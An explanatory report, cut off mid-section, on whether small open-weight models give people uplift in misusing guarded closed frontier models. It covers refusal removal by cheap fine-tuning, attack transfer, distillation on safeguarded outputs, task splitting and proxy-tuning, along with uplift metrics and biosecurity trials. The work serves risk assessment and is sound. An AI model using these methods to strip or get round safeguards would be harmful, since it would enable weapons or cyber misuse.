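# Do small open-weight AI models help people misuse closed frontier models?

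## Open and closed models, and how each is protected against misuse

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers of open-weight models publish the model itself, so anyone can download it, run it privately and alter it. Developers of closed models keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Most frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are closed, and their developers add safeguards meant to stop people from using them for things like cyberattacks or weapons.

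Small open-weight models have much weaker protection. Many people accept this because a small model cannot do much damage. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue for keeping frontier models out of public hands but accept open release of weak systems, because an altered copy can do only limited harm. This reasoning applies to a small model used alone. Someone with a small model on a desktop computer can usually also open an account with a closed service, and it is less obvious what that person can do with both.

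### How a language model produces text

Models work on tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often a hundred thousand or more. Given a stretch of text, the model carries out a long chain of arithmetic and ends with one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, a raw score for how well the token would continue the text. Logits can be negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

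$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Taking exponentials makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup is too", and the vocabulary has three tokens: "hot" with a logit of 2, "salty" with 1 and "loud" with 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software then samples one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Most software also has a temperature setting, which divides all the logits by some number before the softmax step. At a low temperature, the software picks the top-scoring token nearly every time, while a high temperature makes the lower-scoring tokens more likely.

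The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 2 to the logit for "loud" alone multiplies its odds against each of the other words by $e^2$, about 7.4, and raises its probability from 9 to 42 percent, level with "hot". Anyone with access to the logits can therefore steer the text without changing the model.

The fixed numbers in this arithmetic are the model's parameters, or weights, and there are billions of them. Training sets them in stages, as described in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge from an enormous amount of text, and takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, to make it good at a particular job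 or change how it answers. Fine-tuning costs much less than pre-training.

### What a user can see and change

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code so that others can replicate the work. Closed models such as Claude and GPT are available only through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model on someone else's servers. People often say "open source" when they mean open weights, but none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires. The distinction makes little difference for misuse, because a person needs only the weights to misuse a model.

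Someone who downloads a model's weights can read every logit for every token, choose any sampling rule, and fine-tune the model on any examples, all without being monitored, whereas a customer of a closed service sends text and gets text back. Bengio and colleagues describe levels of access that run from models nobody outside the company can use, through apps and APIs, to services that let customers fine-tune a closed model on the developer's machines, and then to downloadable weights and full open source. Some APIs also return a few token probabilities along with the text. A hosting company can offer an open-weight model through an API too, and a customer who uses it only that way sees roughly what a customer of a closed model sees.

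### Three meanings of "small"

Model size is most commonly measured by the number of parameters, and many current models are small by that measure. Google's Gemma 4 family includes a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops with at least 16 gigabytes of memory and a 26-billion-parameter model for more powerful machines (Gangwar, June 2026, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*). Meta's Muse Glimmer, from August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and needs only one consumer graphics card (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is another small model.

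Regulators have preferred a different measure, the amount of computation used in training. Toh and Jain note that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and that a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, roughly a quarter of the EU figure. Compute is a coarse measure, though. Toh and Jain point out that its link to capability changes as training methods become more efficient. It also leaves out whatever a larger model contributed by supplying training examples.

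The hardware someone needs to run a model depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits each one uses. At the usual 16 bits, 35 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes of memory. Compressing them to 4 bits each reduces this to about 17.5 gigabytes, with some loss of quality.

A model can be small by one of the three measures and not by another, as with Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on December 4, 2026. It has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). That makes it mid-sized by parameter count but tiny by computing work per token. It needs 18 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end gaming card can provide, according to a Chinese-language news report, 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). The same report says it scored 25 on an independent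 index of general ability, against 20 for Qwen3.8-27B and 23 for a rival with 124 billion parameters. Parameter count is a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable with every generation.

From here on, a "small" model is one that has about 30 billion parameters or fewer and can run on one workstation. This is a working convention with no legal standing, and a model like Qwen4-35B-A3B is borderline. The argument does not depend on the difference between 30 and 35 billion parameters.

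### The safeguards around a closed model

A request to a closed service has to get past several layers of protection, and they work in quite different ways.

Refusal training is the layer of protection inside the model. The developer fine-tunes the model on demonstrations and on human ratings of its answers, so that it politely refuses harmful requests. In the arithmetic above, the training adjusts the weights until the tokens that begin a refusal get high logits after such a request. Developers also collect attacks that have worked and train the model against them. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a cat-and-mouse game, because developers need examples of a weakness before they can train it away, and attackers keep finding new weaknesses. One crowd-sourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

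Many services also run classifiers, which are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. If a classifier flags a request or an answer, the service can block it even if the main model would have complied. Bengio and colleagues rate these filters as very effective against both accidental harm and misuse, but note that they take extra computing power and that some attacks get past them too. The developer can update a classifier in a day without retraining the main model.

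Refusals and classifiers mostly work on one exchange at a time. Account monitoring covers a customer's behaviour over days or weeks, and lets the company investigate and close an account. But some kinds of misuse leave no obvious trace in the logs, and strict enforcement can shut out researchers whose safety work requires them to ask alarming questions.

Access rules decide who gets an account, how much they can use it and which models they can reach. A company can ask for identity documents, cap the number of requests, or keep its most capable system for organisations it has vetted. AI companies call the identity checks "know your customer", a term borrowed from banking. A company can also change or withdraw the model itself. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back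 to the old one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and whose downloaded copies OpenAI cannot take back.

The layers make misuse slower, more expensive and more likely to be noticed by the company, but not impossible. According to developers' figures collected by Bengio and colleagues, the success rate of one type of attack fell across models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but stayed fairly high.

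### What is left after a download

Refusal training is the only one of these protections that comes with the weights. The classifiers, logs and sign-up page are on the company's servers. Some developers publish a filter alongside an open model, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter off, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. Hosting platforms can delist a dangerous model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual users. It does little to stop a determined user, since other people will have kept copies.

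The refusal training that remains is also easy to undo. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing, which takes little effort because safety training changed how the model responds but left most of its knowledge in place. Toh and Jain cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who reversed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. They also cite work by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the refusals as a side effect.

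Those results concern older models. Developers have since tried to build stronger defences into the weights, with mixed success, but the cost of removing safeguards has not risen much. Casper and colleagues report that independent testers have undone even the most resistant methods within several hundred steps of further training. They add that a model able to withstand thousands of steps might still be stripped of its safeguards in minutes, for tens of dollars. Most people would not need to remove the safeguards themselves, because thousands of text models without them are already available for download.

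Fine-tuning can also remove refusals from closed models when the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Toh and Jain mention one such case. With a closed model, though, the developer runs the training on its own machines, so it can inspect the examples, cancel the job and ban the customer.

Removing a model's refusals changes what it will answer but does not make it more capable. A 12-billion-parameter model that could not plan difficult laboratory work before the change still cannot do so afterwards, and will often give a confident wrong answer instead. Someone who wants more capability without safeguards can use a larger open-weight model. The best of these trailed the closed frontier by only about three months in December 2026, by the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). However, the leading ones are far too large to run on a workstation.

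### A willing weak model and a guarded strong one

So a would-be misuser has two imperfect tools. The small open model is willing, in the sense that its refusals come off for the price of a meal, but it is weak. The closed model is strong, and the company that runs it is trying to keep it from helping. Researchers have studied five ways in which the first might make up for what the second withholds:

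- **Proxy-tuning:** someone fine-tunes a small model, works out how the tuning changed its logits, and adds the same change to the logits of a much larger model.
- **Guided decoding:** one model influences or selects another model's output while the text is still coming out, a broad family to which proxy-tuning belongs.
- **Attack transfer:** an attacker studies an open model at leisure, finds an input that defeats its safeguards, and tries the same input on a closed model.
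- **Distillation:** someone collects a closed model's answers and trains a small model on them, so that the small one takes on part of the larger one's ability.
- **Task splitting:** the closed model does the parts of a job that are hard but look harmless, and the small model does the parts that the closed one would refuse.

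## What counts as uplift, and compared with what

These techniques matter only to the extent that they let a person do more than they could otherwise, which researchers call uplift. A 12-billion-parameter model might be a great help to someone who otherwise has only a search engine and no help to someone who already has a similar model, so a figure for uplift means little unless the comparison is clear.

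### Absolute, marginal and combined uplift

Suppose an evaluator can put a number on the best result a person can get at some task with a given set of tools, and write it as $V$ of those tools. The uplift from a model $m$ can then mean several things:

$$\text{absolute uplift} = V(m) - V(\text{no AI})$$

$$\text{marginal uplift} = V(\text{all existing tools} + m) - V(\text{all existing tools})$$

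$$\text{combined uplift} = V(\text{small} + \text{closed}) - \max\{V(\text{small}),\ V(\text{closed})\}$$

Absolute uplift measures how much a model helps someone who would otherwise have only books and the internet. Marginal uplift measures how much a release adds to what people could do just before it, including with every other model already available. Combined uplift measures how much better a small open model and a closed model do together than the better of the two does alone. In this comparison, the closed model is scored as customers get it, with its safeguards on.

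If the small model alone scores 1, the closed model alone scores 2, and a person using both scores 3.5, the combined uplift is 1.5, the gain over using the closed model alone. If a company then releases another small model exactly like the first, pairing it with the closed model also gives 3.5, so its combined uplift is also 1.5. But its marginal uplift, which measures how much its release adds to what people can already do, is zero because they could already reach 3.5.

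The field uses these terms inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use "uplift" and finds that they contradict each other. RAND, a research institute, uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between one version of a model and the next. "Marginal" also has more than one meaning. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) measures marginal risk against existing alternatives such as closed models, while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) measures it against a world where the attacker uses no language model, which this report calls absolute uplift. Two assessments of the same model can therefore produce very different "marginal" figures from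 the same facts.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about small open models and closed frontier models may have quite different things in mind.

One possibility is that the small model weakens the closed model's safeguards, as in attack transfer. The harmful answer then comes from the closed model. Researchers can test this by measuring how often attacks on the closed model succeed with and without the small model.

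Another is that the closed model's answers make the small model more capable, as in distillation. The closed model's safeguards may never trigger, because the person can get those answers by asking only harmless questions. The small model later produces the harmful answer on a private machine. The relevant comparison is between the small model's scores before and after training.

The two models together may also do what neither can do alone, as in task splitting. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that someone who splits tasks needs both models for every job, while someone who has trained a small model no longer needs the closed one. Testing for a joint effect takes three scores, one for each model alone and one for the pair.

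Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A closed model that never gave a harmful answer would completely solve the problem of weakened safeguards, but someone could still train a small model on its chemistry lessons or give the closed model the innocent-looking part of a plan.

### Comparing a release with what already exists

The standard method for judging open releases comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, who define marginal risk as the extra risk society faces from open models beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

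1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given the first three answers.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assess the risk of automated searches for security holes in software by attackers ranging from lone hackers to governments. Tools for such searches had existed for many years, and defenders use the same tools to find and patch holes first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious users who had succeeded at such searches with an open model, and they expected language models to help defenders too. In February 2024 they judged the marginal risk low, assuming defenders would keep better access to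 the best tools, but they meant this judgment to be revised as models improved. They reached the opposite conclusion about faked sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce, victims had already suffered, and good defences were hard to find.

They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. None of those six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this didn't make the studies wrong. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

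The framework has limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues state themselves. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle whether to release a model, and it covers only threats that somebody has thought of. It is also harder to apply to the question here, because evaluators usually treat a closed model as an alternative to the open one. An evaluator who tests the small model alone, finds it weaker than the closed model, and reports no marginal risk has not measured what a misuser could do with both. The framework allows evaluators to avoid this mistake, since Kapoor and colleagues accept other baselines. An evaluator can compare what a person with access to the closed model could do before and after the small model's release.

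### Performance gap recovered

Researchers who study how far a strong model can help a weak one often report the share of the gap between them that the help closes. Kaunismaa and colleagues call this the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{helped weak} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong} - \text{weak}}$$

In an invented example scored from 0 to 10, a small model scores 1.0 on a dangerous task and a frontier model with no safeguards scores 5.0. After training on the frontier model's harmless answers, the small model scores 2.6. It has gained 1.6 of a possible 4.0, so the PGR is 40 percent.

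The PGR of 40 percent doesn't account for what else is available. If people can already download a model that scores 2.4, the newly trained one has a marginal uplift of 0.2, even though its PGR is still 40 percent.

The figure can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose experts think a model starts to be a real danger at a score of 3.0, so the small model is below the threshold at 2.6. A year later, a new frontier model scores 7.0. If the same original small model can still recover 40 percent of the gap, it now gains 0.4 × 6.0 = 2.4 and reaches 3.4, which is above the threshold. It is unclear whether the share would stay at 40 percent, since a small model may be able to learn a smaller share of what a stronger teacher offers.

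PGR also depends on which model sets the ceiling. The same 3.4 is 40 percent of the gap to the new frontier model but 60 percent of the gap to the old one. Kaunismaa and colleagues report a PGR of 71.1 percent with a newer teacher, measured against an older model's score. On one task, their student's PGR measured this way was well over 100 percent. PGR is negative if the training makes the small model worse.

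Other copies of the weak model, trained on public chemistry textbooks or on the weak model's own answers, gained little or got worse. These controls were needed to test whether the frontier model was what helped, because any extra training could raise the score.

### Grading answers that nobody should try out

All these formulas require a score, but no one can responsibly test weapon instructions by following them, so researchers grade the text instead. Kaunismaa and colleagues studied how well this grading works for chemical weapons, using eight tasks from earlier safety research.

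A common method is the keyword rubric. Researchers collect good answers from a strong model, list the technical terms that recur in them, and count how many appear in the answer under test. This takes little work and is consistent, but an answer can contain all the right terms and still be useless, for instance because its steps are in an impossible order.

In their alternative, anchored comparison, a strong model breaks the task into three or four subgoals and judges how well the answer handles each one compared with a set of reference answers. The score runs from 0 to 8, with 4 meaning as good as the references. The model can penalise a fatal mistake more heavily than a trivial one.

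To compare the methods, they had a model plant realistic mistakes in good answers and checked whether the scores fell. Anchored comparison caught 50.9 percent of the mistakes and the rubric caught 10.5 percent. They also showed chemical weapons experts 120 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair would be more useful to an attacker. Anchored comparison matched the experts' choices 88 percent of the time and the rubric 75 percent. Choosing the longer answer matched them 72 percent of the time, so the rubric's elaborate lists of terms improved on length alone by three percentage points.

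The most telling test used published, expert-checked procedures for harmless chemicals, which should score very well. They contained about 40 percent of the rubric's keywords, the same as answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, while answers from the closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained 82 percent. In anchored comparison, the published procedures scored highest, at 4.6, compared with 2.6 for Claude and 0.8 for Llama. The rubric seems to have measured how much an answer resembled Claude's, so it could overstate the gains of a model trained on Claude's answers. The same 70-billion-parameter student recovered 61.5 percent of the gap by the rubric and 38.8 percent by anchored comparison.

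Anchored comparison is clearly better, but it still missed about half of the planted mistakes, and the judging model can produce false claims. The judging model's agreement with the experts also covers only which of two answers is better, and both answers could be too poor to work.

### Trials with people

Even a perfect grader would only be grading text. To cause harm, a person also has to get materials and equipment, carry out the steps by hand, notice when something has gone wrong, and avoid getting caught. A plan with nine correct steps and one error that makes it fail may still earn a high score. Trials with human participants test more directly whether AI helps, by giving some people AI and others only the internet.

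The effect was large on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several mid-2025 frontier models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert score. However, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The groups were small, with 10 people who had no science background and alternated between having AI and not, and 47 who had a science background.

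Laboratory work produced different results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus frontier models with safety classifiers turned off. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that model the work of producing a virus, using a harmless one. In the AI group, 5.2 percent finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 and 12 percent.

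So few people finished that Hong and colleagues estimate the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, the AI group did about 1.4 times as well, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This counts against a very large benefit from those models, but the results are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. The trial also left out buying the materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the tasks into one project.

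Novices in the trial failed partly because the models often gave them bad advice, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), who checked the participants' chat logs and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Many people had taken the result as proof that a lack of hands-on skill is what stops novices. In one task, participants had to make a choice at the computer before starting the laboratory work. In the AI group, 56 people appeared to have chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41 percent, not the 21 percent implied by the earlier count. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue from their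 own laboratory experience that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Nobody will know how much difference this makes until someone repeats the trial with current models.

Some newer trials come closer to measuring marginal uplift by comparing one model with another. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, people had eight hours to speed up a piece of software with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's final result, which made them 1.8 times as fast. *Section 2*, Anthropic's online summary of its safety evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports a similar comparison in virology. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and no one produced a complete protocol.

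Such trials are rare and easy to spoil. When the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) reviewed seven developers, it credited only Anthropic with one, which had 8 to 10 people per group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for these evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI, so the control group may get AI help unintentionally, and that participants with little incentive may not try very hard. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further and, based on its own pilot, recommends replacing statistical tests with detailed descriptions of how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions would help explain results like Hong's, but a regulator deciding about a release will probably still want a numerical estimate.

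Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author suggests running large trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if they find something worrying, but acknowledges that this works only for releases a company can reverse, which rules out open weights.

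None of these trials compared people who had only a closed model with people who also had a small open one. The uplift people get from using both is therefore unmeasured, and most of the evidence on it comes from automated scores.

### Two hard cases

The 38.8 percent figure comes from a student model with 70 billion parameters, more than twice this report's limit for a small model, so it isn't evidence about small models. The 8-billion-parameter student in the same study recovered 24.7 percent. Comparing the two percentages is misleading because each student has its own starting point. Suppose the large student starts at 2.0, the small one at 1.0, and the frontier model is at 5.0. If the large student recovers 39 percent of its gap to the frontier model, it reaches about 3.2. If the small one recovers 25 percent of its gap, it reaches 2.0, where the large one was before training. The small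 student would then add nothing for anyone able to run the large model.

Quite a few people can run a 70-billion-parameter model. It needs about 35 gigabytes of memory when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which two good consumer graphics cards can supply. The 70-billion-parameter student, Llama 3.3, dates from 2024, and a good 27-billion-parameter model from late 2026 may well be a better student. Reports of this kind of result are much more useful when they give the student's size and its scores before and after training.

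The other hard case is a new small model that does nothing a free one doesn't already do. Its marginal uplift is zero, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that the added risk is minimal when the capability is already cheap and easy to get. This reasoning is sound but limited, because models with equal test scores may differ in how easy they are to run or train further, and because the baseline rises as better models are released. Suppose the best public model scores 1.0, the danger threshold is 3.0, and each new release adds 0.2. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal uplift, yet the tenth release reaches the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope and objects to it especially for open weights, which no one can withdraw once the total gets too high. A developer can guard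 against it by also comparing each release with the models available on a fixed past date.

A small model that truly duplicates an existing one stays harmless by this measure, even after a better closed model is released. If the closed model lifts the new small model from 2.6 to 3.4, it lifts the existing one by the same amount. The extra 0.8 is marginal uplift from the closed release, and the closed model's developer won't find it by checking how often that model refuses.

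## Proxy-tuning: shifting a large model's word choices with two small ones

Fine-tuning a large model takes far more hardware than running it, and customers can fine-tune a closed model only if its developer sells that as a service. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called proxy-tuning to get round both obstacles. Someone fine-tunes a small model instead and adds the resulting change in its logits to the large model's logits as the large model produces text. The large model's weights don't change, so in principle the method works without access to them.

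### How the arithmetic works

Proxy-tuning runs three models side by side: the large one, a small one, and a fine-tuned copy of the small one. All three receive the same text so far, and each gives a logit to every token in the vocabulary. For each token, the software then calculates

$$z = z_{\text{large}} + (z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

Softmax and sampling then work as usual, and all three models receive the chosen token before the next calculation.

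The tuned small model's logits reflect everything it has learned, including its limited knowledge of many facts. Subtracting the untuned copy's logits removes most of that and leaves roughly what the tuning changed.

Suppose a company wants its emails to sound friendlier, and the large model is about to produce the first word. The company has fine-tuned a small model on chatty emails. With invented numbers and a vocabulary of three words, the calculation looks like this:

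| | "Dear" (formal) | "Hey" (casual) | "Hello" (neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logit | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Small model's logit, tuned | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Small model's logit, untuned | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Offset (tuned minus untuned) | −1.0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Large model's new logit | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Probability before | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Probability after | 17% | 77% | 6% |

The large model scored "Dear" highest on its own, but with the offsets added it will usually open with "Hey". It still scores every later word. If the email next gives a delivery date, and the tuning on chatty emails had no effect on dates, the offsets there are close to zero and the large model's highest-scoring date remains the most likely.

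The user can also multiply the offsets by a number to make the steering weaker or stronger. "Hey" has a probability of 51 percent at half strength and 96 percent at double strength. Liu and colleagues mostly left the multiplier at 1, but they varied it on a set of questions designed to invite false answers. Stronger steering made the answers steadily more truthful, but they were most informative at a multiplier of 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often.

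### Earlier uses of the formula

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the formula in *DExperts* to make the output of GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. They fine-tuned one model, the expert, on inoffensive online comments and another, the anti-expert, on toxic comments. Then they added the difference between the two models' logits to GPT-2's logits. Without steering, GPT-2 had a 52 percent chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. This fell to 13 percent with an expert and anti-expert as large as the GPT-2 model they were steering, and to 12 percent with much smaller ones. About 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough to reduce toxicity about as much as the best rival method.

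Another experiment used a pair of small models tuned on positive and negative film reviews. Adding the difference between the two made the large model's text more cheerful, and subtracting it made the text gloomier. The same method can therefore make a model safer or less safe, depending on who chooses the training examples.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, arrived at the same formula by a different route. They started from an identity that holds for any fine-tuned model and any answer $y$:

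$$P_{\text{tuned}}(y) = P_{\text{base}}(y) \times \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)}$$

The first factor contains what the model learned in pre-training, and the ratio contains what fine-tuning changed. They call the logarithm of that ratio the "behavior delta". Their method, emulated fine-tuning, takes the first factor from a large model and the ratio from a small one. The result approximates the effect of fine-tuning the large model. It is inexact partly because an exact calculation would have to cover every possible complete answer, while the software adjusts one token at a time.

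A related method, contrastive decoding, uses no tuned model. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtracted a small model's log probability for each token from a large model's. Small models are more prone to repeat themselves and wander off topic, so the subtraction favours tokens to which only the large model gives a high probability. Used alone, it can also favour nonsense. In one example the highest-scoring token was "NetMessage", to which the large model gave a probability near zero and the small model an even lower one. Li and colleagues therefore excluded any token that the large model gave less than a tenth of the probability of its top choice.

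Regrouping the terms of the proxy-tuning formula shows the connection:

$$z = z_{\text{small, tuned}} + (z_{\text{large}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

In this form, someone starts with a small tuned model and adds the bracket, which is whatever the larger model gained from its larger pre-training. This form is more useful for studying misuse because it separates what the person already has from what the large model adds.

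### What steering did for Llama 2

Liu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 2, a family of open-weight models that Meta released in 2023. Each size came in an untuned version and a "chat" version fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers used the two 7-billion-parameter models to steer the untuned 70-billion-parameter model, then compared the result with the 70B chat model.

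| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B steered | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Maths word problems, % correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Hateful prompts, % toxic output | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice, % correct | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Misleading questions, open-ended, % true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

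On average, steering closed 88 percent of the gap between the untuned 70B model and the chat version, while requiring fine-tuning of only a small model. But that average depends heavily on how low the untuned model scored to begin with. It scored 3.7 on open-ended instructions, mainly because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The 7B chat model, which had that training, scored 82.5 on its own.

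For someone who already has the small chat model, steering the large model added 9 points on maths, closing 31 percent of the gap between the small and large chat models. On the multiple-choice questions, it closed 27 percent of the gap. Most of the headline figure therefore reflects what the small model could already do.

On code, steering a larger model gave little or no gain over using the small tuned model alone. The small model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 on a large amount of extra code. On one programming test it solved 68.9 percent of the problems alone, and the 70B model it steered solved 70.7 percent. On another test the small model solved 53.6 percent alone, and the steered 70B model solved 50.6 percent. A steered 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the small model alone on both tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that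 larger-scale general pre-training adds little once a small model has specialised in a subject.

Fine-tuning the 7B model for a single task made the pair work better. After training on trivia questions, the small model answered 55.8 percent correctly, the steered 70B model 62.7 percent, and a 70B model with the same training 63.1 percent. Steering therefore closed nearly all of the gap between the small model and the trained large one. After training on maths problems, the figures were 40.6, 53.9 and 67.9 percent, so steering closed only about half of the gap. One plausible explanation is that the steered model can recall facts the large model already holds, while fine-tuning the large model directly helps more with working through a problem.

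*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 11 language tests, using pairs of open models from four families. In every family, the fully fine-tuned smaller model alone scored higher than the larger model with ordinary proxy-tuning, which is a further reason for caution. With Qwen3, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 90.8 percent alone, while the proxy-tuned 14-billion-parameter model averaged 84.0. The larger models were at most about twice the size of the smaller ones, so they had less to contribute than a 70B model would. The paper also introduced an improved version of proxy-tuning that trains the small model with some guidance from the large one's outputs. This version outscored the smaller model alone in three of the four families, by one to two points.

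### Style, habits and capability

Most of this fits the view that a small model can change a large model's manner more easily than its ability. Liu and colleagues found that the words steering made most likely on the misleading questions included the openings of phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "I cannot provide". In the maths answers, steering changed the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up a calculation, more than twice as much as the right-hand side, where it states the result.

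Mitchell and colleagues tested the separate effects of scaling up pre-training and fine-tuning in three families of models. Combining a large pre-trained model with small-scale fine-tuning mostly made answers more factual, and gave nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model had over a small one. Combining a small pre-trained model with large-scale fine-tuning mostly made answers more helpful. GPT-4 judged the answers and agreed with human fact-checkers in only 61 percent of cases, but when Mitchell and colleagues carefully examined a sample of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77 percent of them.

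The distinction between manner and ability is less clear for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to steer Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that had not been trained to reason this way. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the small model scored 16.2 percent, the large model 14.6 percent, and the large model with steering 22.5 percent. Across six tests in maths, science and coding, steering raised the large model's performance by 21.5 percent in relative terms.

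The small model seems to have contributed a habit of checking. Where the large model would otherwise have continued, steering made it more likely to write "Wait" and then go back over its work. Forcing "Wait" into the large model's answers without the small model's guidance did not give the same improvement, so the steering did more than lengthen the text. This habit is arguably a matter of style, but it helped the large model solve problems that neither model could solve alone.

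Steering still improved the 32B model much less than full training did. It closed 45 percent of the gap to a version that other researchers had trained on a thousand worked examples, and 30 percent of the gap to one trained on 800,000. Both versions were also open-weight, so anyone with the hardware to run the steered combination could have run the better of them instead. The combination therefore provided little or no marginal uplift.

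### The closed models

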